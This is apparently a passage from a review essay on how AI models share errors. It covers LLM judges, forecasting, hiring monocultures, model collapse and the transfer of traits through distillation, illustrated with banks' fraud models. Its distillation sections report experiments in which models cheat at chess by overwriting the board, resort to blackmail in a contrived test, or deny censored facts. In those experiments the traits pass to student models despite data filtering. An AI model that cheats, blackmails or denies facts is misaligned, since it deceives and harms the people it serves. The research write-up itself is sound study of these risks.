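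Kohli then simulated nine independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones at each level of difficulty. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real vote, which barely beat the best single model at 71.8%. Allowing for difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall with three levels, and 13.5% with ten. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges.

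People largely agree on most of the questions that all the models get wrong. In about half of the cases where all nine models were wrong, they reported a contradiction where most people saw none. Item response theory, fitted only to the models' answers, could classify these questions as hard, but comparing those answers with people's suggests a shared bias.

The errors of the newest models measured so far overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6-sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Grok 4.5 from xAI. The models had to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases from a test called RewardBench, and their accuracies ranged from 91% to 93%. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often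 as independent models would. Five small models with downloadable weights were right on only 66% of the same cases, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.20.

Models whose errors are more correlated can still fail together less often. Putting these averages into the formula for joint failure shows that two of the frontier models (the strongest ones) are both wrong on about 5% of cases, compared with 16% for two of the small ones. Better models therefore make a bank safer, but adding a second model removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. When one frontier model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small models.

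Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, measured by how the small models had done. The average correlation between frontier models hardly changed on RewardBench (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a test about safe responses. This rules out only the kind of difficulty that small models' errors reveal. Those errors are a poor guide to what frontier models get wrong, since the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07.

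Wrong labels are another possible cause. Suppose 4% of RewardBench's labels are wrong, so models that judge those cases correctly are marked wrong. If three models are each marked wrong on 8% of cases and their real errors are independent, their measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation in a group of ten small-model judges. But those judges make so many errors that wrong labels account for only a small share of them, which is not true of models that are right 92% of the time. The correlation of 0.56 may therefore overstate how often frontier models are really wrong together.

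### Forecasts and simulated markets

Forecasting largely avoids the problem of wrong answer keys, because forecasts are checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some models' training data might have included the outcomes, so Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty, and the correlation was then 0.78.

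Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range from earlier research on different questions. The comparison is also hard to interpret because forecasters' errors can correlate simply because events are unpredictable. For example, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors are identical on each question. Spiro did not adjust for how predictable the events were. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared bias.

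*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, June 2026) compared five models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and an open OpenAI model that the researchers had trained further on forecasting. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more.

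Aitchison and colleagues then scored all 101 permitted ways of averaging five forecasts from these models, with at most three forecasts from any one model. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight 100, leaving Grok 4 out of the best team lowered the score by 1.7 points, even though Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. With 113 questions and no confidence intervals, the ranking could easily change with different questions, but it illustrates why a buyer should consider more than a model's individual score.

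Many copies of one model are the extreme case of shared mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (June 2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues simulated markets in which ten AI agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to 1.4 forecasters with uncorrelated errors. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, and a market of forty agents did no better than the single agent.

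Agents in such a market can see the current price, so they may partly follow one another. Begin and colleagues also ran agents separately, using four small models from different developers. The correlation between runs of the same model was 0.68, which would make ten agents worth 1.4 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten agents worth 2.2 independent ones.

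They trace much of the same-model correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred one. The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of its Tulu 3 models from before and after this step. With preference training, the correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the model with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%.

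These figures compare runs of the same model, so they show that preference training makes a model's answers more consistent, but not that it makes different providers' models more alike. Hossain and colleagues came closer to testing this by training three small models from different developers with another preference-learning method. The correlation among judges built on those models fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of providers' much longer training.

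### What a change of provider buys

Several of the 2026 studies measured how strongly models' errors correlate, both within a family of related models and across families. The most recent, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026), had 15 open-weight models from five families accept or reject true and false claims. The two figures in each row of this table can be compared with each other, but the tasks differ too much to compare rows.

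| Study | Models and task | Same model or family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, June 2026 | 15 models, mixture of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, June 2026 | the same 15 models, harder academic questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Begin and colleagues, June 2026 | 4 small models, repeated runs of one model against different models | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Hossain and colleagues, September 2026 | 6 frontier models, choosing the better response | 0.40 | 0.42 |
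| Gorbett and colleagues, November 2026 | 15 open-weight models, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The large drop in the table comes between repeated runs of one model and runs of different models. Moving from a provider's other models to a rival's makes less difference, and it made none among the frontier models. A bank that runs one model five times would gain a good deal by adding a second model, but it may get much of that gain by choosing another model from its current provider.

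Even a real fall in correlation may do little for safety. When two models have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula for joint failure becomes

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a bank has two models that each miss 10% of frauds, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, so 5.5% of frauds get past both. The bank replaces one with a model from another family that misses 15%, and the correlation falls to 0.4. Now 5.8% of frauds get past both, so the more varied pair is slightly less safe.

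Gorbett and colleagues found a similar balance in practice. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a bank would learn far more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking that the two models come from different vendors.

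Testing normally requires known answers, and a bank may not learn for months which payments were fraudulent. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that doesn't need them. The tester asks two models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is below 72 and, separately, whether it is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this must share an error. In written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the test. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

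Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose varied models before seeing any of their mistakes. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers, and estimated how much structure two models shared by measuring how much better their answers compressed together than apart. After adjusting for answer length, accuracy and similarity of meaning, they found that pairs that shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The average correlation between difference in structure and shared wrong answers was a modest −0.22, and it weakened to about −0.11 when they used a better measure of meaning.

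Tieman and Markou then used the measure to select teams of five. Under a majority vote, the selected teams gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for other teams of equal accuracy. The researchers think the effect is modest partly because the models on the market differ so little.

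## What shared errors do to people who are judged by many institutions

When a bank wrongly refuses an honest exporter, the exporter can apply to another bank, but that helps little if the second bank's model makes the same mistake. Systemic exclusion occurs when a person is rejected by every institution they apply to. Most research on it concerns hiring, because people usually apply to several employers and software often screens the applications.

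Average error rates don't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes three hypothetical companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers, but if no one is rejected more than once, everyone gets at least two.

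### How many people every employer rejects

Kim and colleagues used language models' scores for 60 real CVs to simulate a job market. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random, used it to rank the CVs for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got none, so 20 applications gave about the same chance of an interview as five or six independent ones. If all the firms had used one model, 75% of applicants would have got no interviews.

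These figures don't separate mistakes from sound judgement. Twenty perfect judges would all pick the same quarter of the CVs and would also leave 75% of applicants without an interview. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the excluded CVs may have been poor fits for the job.

Toups and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could identify mistakes. They used a 2020–2022 audit that tested three rival commercial AI services on each of eleven datasets. The services, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, recognised emotions in faces, spoken commands, or the sentiment of a text. On every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When the most accurate service failed, the other two also failed about half the time.

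Improvements to a service mostly helped people whom at least one rival already served correctly. When a service improved, only 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. One update to Amazon's sentiment service fixed its errors on 78 texts that both rivals misread, but introduced errors on 78 others that they also misread. Uneven difficulty could produce the same pattern, since the cases that every service gets wrong are probably the hardest to fix.

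These services are now several generations old. Toups and colleagues made one comparison with human judges, who were no more varied than the models. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than those of two AI models. But the models failed together on dark skin 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance, and on the lightest skin slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

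*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured real decisions on a much larger scale, using records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played online games, and a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused each applicant's results for 330 days. Different employers' models therefore assessed a person on largely the same evidence.

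The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If they had done so independently, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 20 people, were rejected from all ten.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. The researchers then simulated the applicants applying to more positions than they really had, adding only positions that shared applicants with their original choices. They needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

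The researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. Some of the excess may therefore reflect real differences between applicants, since a weak applicant is rejected more often even by unrelated judges. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US companies. Total rejection there was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. But the economists had made the CVs about equally appealing, which removed much of the variation in quality that would make rejections cluster. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the excess at pymetrics came from sharing a vendor.

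### Why a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Shared errors can also hurt the institutions that make them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two firms' evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

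Suppose there are three candidates, one good and two who would contribute almost nothing. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If that factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, the evaluators put the good candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 60.2% of the time.

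If both firms use their evaluators, the first firm misses the good candidate 42.9% of the time. The second firm then uses its own separate ranking and hires that candidate in 73% of those cases, so one of the firms hires the good candidate 88.4% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the first firm misses the good candidate only 39.8% of the time. But the second firm has to choose from the same ranking and hires that candidate in only 69% of those cases, so one of the firms hires the good candidate 87.6% of the time.

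Each firm still has a reason to adopt the algorithm. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate:

| | Rival uses its evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluators | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Each firm improves its own chance by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 44.2% to 43.8%. The total is highest, at 89.4%, when only one firm adopts it, because that combines the more accurate ranking with a second opinion.

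Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some algorithm creates this trap whenever two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

The loss is usually small. In this example, it disappears if the algorithm puts the good candidate first 62% of the time instead of 60%. The loss is about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, and there is none under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, report more generally that if firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*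 (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models.

Firms can also reduce the loss by using the algorithm's ranking strategically, which greatly improves results in the model of *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). For example, a firm that expects every rival to pursue the top candidate might do better to approach someone further down the list.

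### When the number of jobs is fixed

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, challenge the idea that exclusion grows as employers' judgements become more alike. They point out that firms with vacancies keep making offers until they fill them. If there are 50 jobs for 100 people, 50 people go without under any method of selection. A common algorithm changes who gets the jobs and which jobs they get.

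A shared ranking can also make applicants better off on average. Suppose two firms have 25 jobs each, and half of the 100 applicants prefer each firm. If the firms use the same ranking, both make offers to the same top 50 people. Everyone with an offer has two, so all 50 can take the job they prefer.

Now suppose the two rankings are unrelated. Each firm needs to make only about 29 offers, because fewer of the people it chooses also have an offer from the other firm. About 50 people still get jobs, but only 29 of them get the one they prefer. The other 21 have an offer only from their second choice. Peng and Garg prove more generally that, in a market with very many applicants whose preferences are evenly spread across firms, everyone who gets a job under a common algorithm gets their first choice.

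A common algorithm can leave some strong applicants without a job. When firms evaluate applicants independently, an applicant needs a high score from only one firm. If there are many firms and extreme errors are rare, the best applicants almost always get one, and nearly all the jobs go to them. With a common algorithm, a strong applicant who gets an unlucky score gets it everywhere, and the job goes to a weaker applicant whom the algorithm overrated. A common algorithm may therefore improve an applicant's chance of getting a favourite job but reduce their chance of getting any job.

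Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating markets in which each firm had one job and applicants ranked the firms at random. When all firms used one language model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, but the firms were worse at hiring the people human reviewers had rated highest. The best hires came when firms used each provider's latest model. Those models' judgements were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more than variety in these simulations.

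Extra applications also help less when firms share an algorithm. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made applicants about seven times as likely to get a job when the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model. Peng and Garg see a benefit in this, because it reduces the advantage of wealthier applicants, who can often afford to apply to more places.

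Independent judgements help firms because together they contain more information, which a shared algorithm can also use. Hedden and Raghavan simulated three ways of hiring from 1,000 candidates. A single ranking that averaged all the firms' independent estimates chose the best people, separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. The averaged ranking needs estimates with independent errors, but the language models on the market are far less independent than one would expect from their number.

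Peng and Garg's reply applies to jobs and university places, but not to bank accounts, because a bank that refuses an honest exporter doesn't have to give the account to someone else. If every bank accepts all customers who score above a fixed threshold, more people can get an account when one bank uses a different model. Hedden and Raghavan accept this reasoning for fixed thresholds, but object that in hiring it amounts to assuming more jobs. That objection doesn't apply to banks. However, using different models also gives a criminal more chances to find a bank that will open an account.

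### Whether exclusion wrongs the person

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions are a moral concern only in special circumstances, such as when the same algorithm or different algorithms that rely on the same data arbitrarily exclude a person in many places. On this view, buying from several providers doesn't solve the problem if their models learned from the same data.

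According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel has since developed the argument to say that the people a system excludes could reasonably reject it if a cheap, workable alternative would exclude fewer people, rather than the same number of different people. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to make some of its screening decisions at random.

Random choice can greatly reduce exclusion even if all firms share one model. Suppose 20 firms each have 25 interviews to offer to the same 100 applicants. If they all interview the model's top 25, the other 75 people get no interviews. If each firm instead interviews the top 20 and draws the other five at random from the remaining 80, each of those 80 people has a 15/16 chance of being passed over by any one firm and a (15/16)²⁰ chance, or about 28%, of being passed over by all 20. Only about 22 people then get no interview, close to the share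 in Kim and colleagues' simulation with 20 randomly chosen models. The drawback is that each firm gives five interviews to people the model ranked lower, which matters little if the model's scores barely distinguish those candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan object that an interview is worth little if it doesn't lead to a job, and a lottery creates no jobs. They also question a broader case for randomising, which draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have unequal claims to something scarce, each should have a chance in proportion to their claim. Hedden and Raghavan reply that fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if the fair chances were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate would be closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

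That reply is most convincing when the ranking reflects merit. It is less convincing for the strong applicants in Peng and Garg's model who have a good claim to a job but get none, because every employer uses the same algorithm and it gave them an unlucky score.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a common algorithm makes a whole social group more likely to be shut out. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, using just one would guarantee that a group was shut out. But if no algorithm did, a single one could never shut out a whole group, while a mixture might by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect in a single algorithm.

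What auditors detect in the pymetrics records still depends on how they group the data. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes that test. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed it for Black applicants.

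Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously, which is that if every employer rejects someone, nobody finds out that the rejection was a mistake. They simulated 1,000 people who each chose between two options, picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone shared one record of results, an unlucky start could lead them all to abandon the better option. The population as a whole identified the better option more often when separate groups kept their own records.

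### Training models that fail on different people

If shared training data makes models fail the same people, a developer might try to train models whose mistakes affect different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) investigates how far this is possible with a single dataset. It cites *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) to support the idea that shared components, such as a base model, make separate systems exclude the same individuals.

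One measure of shared errors is the probability that all k models misjudge a given person. Suppose a model trained on a random sample of data would misjudge someone 30% of the time. Training five models on independent samples would take five times as much data, but the probability that all five misjudge that person would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

A developer may be able to get a similar benefit from one sample, depending on what causes the mistakes. Many training methods involve random choices, such as the model's starting values, and training again with new ones may correct a mistake they caused. But if the sample itself is misleading about a person, every new run is likely to repeat the mistake.

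Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated training works for replicable methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples when their random choices stay the same. The mistakes of such a method depend mainly on those random choices, so the chance that every run misjudges the same person shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

In the worst case, no training method can make up for missing data. If a group of qualified applicants makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, even if the models are highly accurate overall. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1% takes about 4,600 records. More generally, Cohen and colleagues prove that reducing the joint error for some people to a level γ can require increasing the data by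 a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

A developer who cares about the average person instead of the worst-off one can split the data in half and train a model on each half. Each model learns from less data, so it is likely to be less accurate. But Cohen and colleagues show, for problems where a perfect rule exists, that the average chance of both models being wrong can be lower than the error rate of one model trained on all the data. In that case, two firms that each used one of these models would make more mistakes individually than if they shared the single model, but fewer applicants would be wrongly rejected by both.

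## Models trained on one another's outputs

An error can pass between models that never exchange a message, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Suppose bank B's supplier trains its next fraud model on past verdicts from bank A's model. If bank A's model clears every payment that looks like a hospital invoice, the new model may learn to do the same, and both banks would then share a blind spot even though they have different suppliers.

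Text written by models reaches new models in two ways. Some of it ends up on the web, where developers collect it with other training data. In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Both couple models to one another, but over months instead of seconds.

### How repeated training loses rare material

Model collapse is the decline that occurs when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. One cause is chance. Suppose one passage in 500 mentions a fact, and each generation learns from 1,000 passages written by the previous one. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, there is a 13.5% chance that none of the first 1,000 passages mentions the fact. If that happens, later generations can't recover it, because it is missing from their training text. After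 ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 71%.

Real models also distort what they learn, which speeds up the decline. Hodel and West (2025) report in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* that fresh human-written text slows the decline but in most experiments has not stopped it completely. They tested whether a group of models learning from a shared pool of output would decline less than a single model, since one model might keep what another loses.

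Hodel and West measured variety with the Hill–Shannon index, which ecologists use to count species while giving less weight to rare ones:

D = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the share of model i. Four equally common models give D = 4. If three of our five banks use model A and the other two use models B and C, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum in brackets comes to 0.95, and D = e^0.95, or about 2.6. Three models in unequal use therefore count as 2.6 equally common ones.

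Unlike the effective number based on correlated errors, the index does not depend on how the models behave. Five models with one bank each count as five, even if they all make the same mistakes.

### Ten rounds of self-training

Hodel and West ran the experiment separately with two small, old language models, Meta's OPT-125m and OpenAI's GPT-2. They divided about 7,500 short Wikipedia passages at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each of 16 copies had about 470 passages. All copies had equal weight, so D equaled the number of copies.

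In each round, every model trained on its share of the text and then wrote a continuation for each passage in its original share. The researchers pooled the continuations, shuffled them and divided them equally among the models as training text for the next round. The models trained on human-written text only in the first of the ten rounds. After each round, the researchers measured the models' perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A value of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

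Groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over the ten rounds, with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. The single model was best in the first round but then quickly got worse. The group of 16 started badly but improved and almost caught up with the group of four.

The first version of the paper presented this as an optimal level of diversity. The second version shows that the optimum rises with the number of rounds and was still rising when the researchers extended the OPT-125m runs to 20 rounds. The optimum also depends on model size. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters instead of 124 million, the best number of models after ten rounds was 16, the largest number tried, so the true optimum could be higher. More training text lowered the optimum. We therefore can't take four, or any other number from this experiment, as the right number of models for a real market.

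When there are too many models, each one learns from too little text and performs badly. This hurts most in the first round, when the text is still genuine. The first version of the paper attributes the failure of a single model to its limited ability to represent the full mixture of text. The model's output becomes narrower and less accurate, and training on a lot of bad text can do more harm than training on a little. Several models, each fitted to a different part of the mixture, can together cover more of it.

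The second version adds that the same text can help one model and harm another. Training text is useful to a model if it resembles genuine text more closely than the model's own output does. A pool of machine-written text might therefore improve 16 poorly trained models but damage one that started out well. Hodel and West also tested a simpler explanation, that the group of 16 wrote better text. They trained fresh copies of OPT-125m on text from the single model and on text from the group, and the results were similar.

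The main experiment can't isolate the effect of variety because adding models also reduces the text each one gets. The second version includes fairer comparisons between pairs of models. One OPT-125m and one GPT-2 did better together than two copies of either. Two models that started with different text also did better than two that started with the same text, although the first pair had twice as much distinct text between them. Increasing the number of similar models did not prevent collapse.

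Variety slowed the decline in these experiments, but it also shrank. In every group, the range of perplexities across models and passages narrowed between the first round and the last. The researchers treat that range as a sign of how much variety the group can express. They did not measure whether the models failed on the same cases, which is what matters to the banks. They also note that if the large providers already train on most of the accessible web, they may be able to make their training data differ only by each using less of the web.

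### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Distillation offers a more direct test of whether differences between models stop a trait from spreading. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. They told a teacher to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. When they trained a student on the remaining answers, it came to prefer owls too.

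This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same limit for a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer questions that did not involve counting or spelling. Training a student with the same base on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Nvidia's Nemotron, trained on a Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a copy trained on answers from a Qwen model without the skill. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

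Failures can spread in the same way between models with a common base. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model that cheats at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Student models trained only on lists of numbers generated by the teacher cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A supplier that removes every suspicious example from a teacher's output may therefore still pass on the teacher's faults if its own model has the same base.

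*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why the base model matters. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. That shift also changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, in ways that are unrelated to owls and depend on that model's quirks. A student with the same base model can predict the numbers better by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, students picked up almost none of the preference.

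Number lists linked to a trait in one model are not linked to the same trait in a model with a different base. The researchers tested this with ten animal and emotion traits in a Qwen model and an OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. Shifting a model towards a trait usually helped it predict number lists from a copy of itself with that trait. But shifting the OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting the Qwen model's lists.

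A single shift does not explain everything the student models learned. The best one Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters raised accuracy to only 48.8%. It got no counts above the training range right, while their best student got 11.1% of them right.

The barrier between different base models is also incomplete. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on one million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

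Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is even when the models share a base. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributed it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. They found no transfer when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues found that transfer does occur in that case but takes far more data. When they trained the whole student model on 25,800 lists, it named the cat 3% of the time, but with 500,000 lists the preference transferred strongly.

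Tests can also miss the trait. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model with an instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given that instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. A bank could miss an inherited fault if it tests a model with different instructions from those used in training.

Repeated copying weakens a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through ten generations of students and reports a large drop at the first step and a slower decline over the next nine.

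### Ordinary text crosses between model families

Number lists are an extreme case because, unlike ordinary text, they carry no meaning that a different model could use. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which teacher models with a strong preference, such as for Catholicism, answered everyday questions. The preference passed to models from other families even after a filter removed answers that mentioned the subject. About one answer in 200 still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". Feng and colleagues used a different filter that caught more of these hints. In one setting, which they tested only once, student models named Catholicism about half as often.

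False claims can also pass from one model to another. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Conmy trained a small Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general questions. The Qwen model denied about 44% of documented facts in a test on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. A filter found only four training answers on such subjects. Even when trained without the flagged answers, the Llama model denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions on China with honest answers from a Google model to the training set cut the rate to about 5%.

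But the transfer sometimes failed when the student and teacher came from different model families. Conmy also used a Google model as the teacher, which resorted to blackmail in nearly every run of a contrived test. Training on its answers raised a Nemotron model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but a Qwen base model stayed at 0% to 1%.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 questions. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM 5.1, or the data used to train the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. Some Gemini models doubt that the year is 2026 when they read documents from that year. A bank's model with this fault might treat a genuine invoice as a forgery. Gemini 3 Flash kept the fault when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's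 answers, but largely lost it when trained on the other sources. A tendency to blackmail in a contrived test also passed from the teacher model to the student, while a tendency to express distress did not.

Distillation can make models more or less alike. Models from rival providers may pick up the same fault if they all learn from the same teacher, and two models with the same base may become less similar if they learn from different teachers.

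### Whether distillation makes providers' errors more alike

Developers train models on answers from rivals' models. Google DeepMind notes, for example, that the answers used to train Olmo 3 came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that models trained on another model's answers reproduce its characteristic sentence patterns. However, models with similar styles do not necessarily make similar mistakes.

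*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports that student models trained on a teacher's probability scores for encrypted network traffic came to score cases more like that teacher than like another one. A student trained only on the teacher's final labels showed no such shift. A fraud model trained only on a rival's verdicts might likewise inherit less of the rival's judgement than one trained on the rival's scores. A language model's written answer reveals much more than a label, so the label-only result may not apply to ordinary distillation of language models.

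The experiments by Conmy and Google DeepMind tracked particular traits. They did not measure whether distillation changes how often a student and a teacher from another provider fail on the same questions. A bank needs to know this. Shared failures could become more or less frequent, because distillation can make a student more like its teacher but also more accurate.

For example, suppose a teacher model misses 8% of frauds and a student model misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses. Then 3.8% of frauds get past both. If distillation cuts the student's misses to 12% but raises the correlation to 0.5, then 5.4% get past both, so a bank that uses the two together is less safe even though the student has improved. If the correlation rises only to 0.3, then 3.6% get past both, and the bank is slightly safer.

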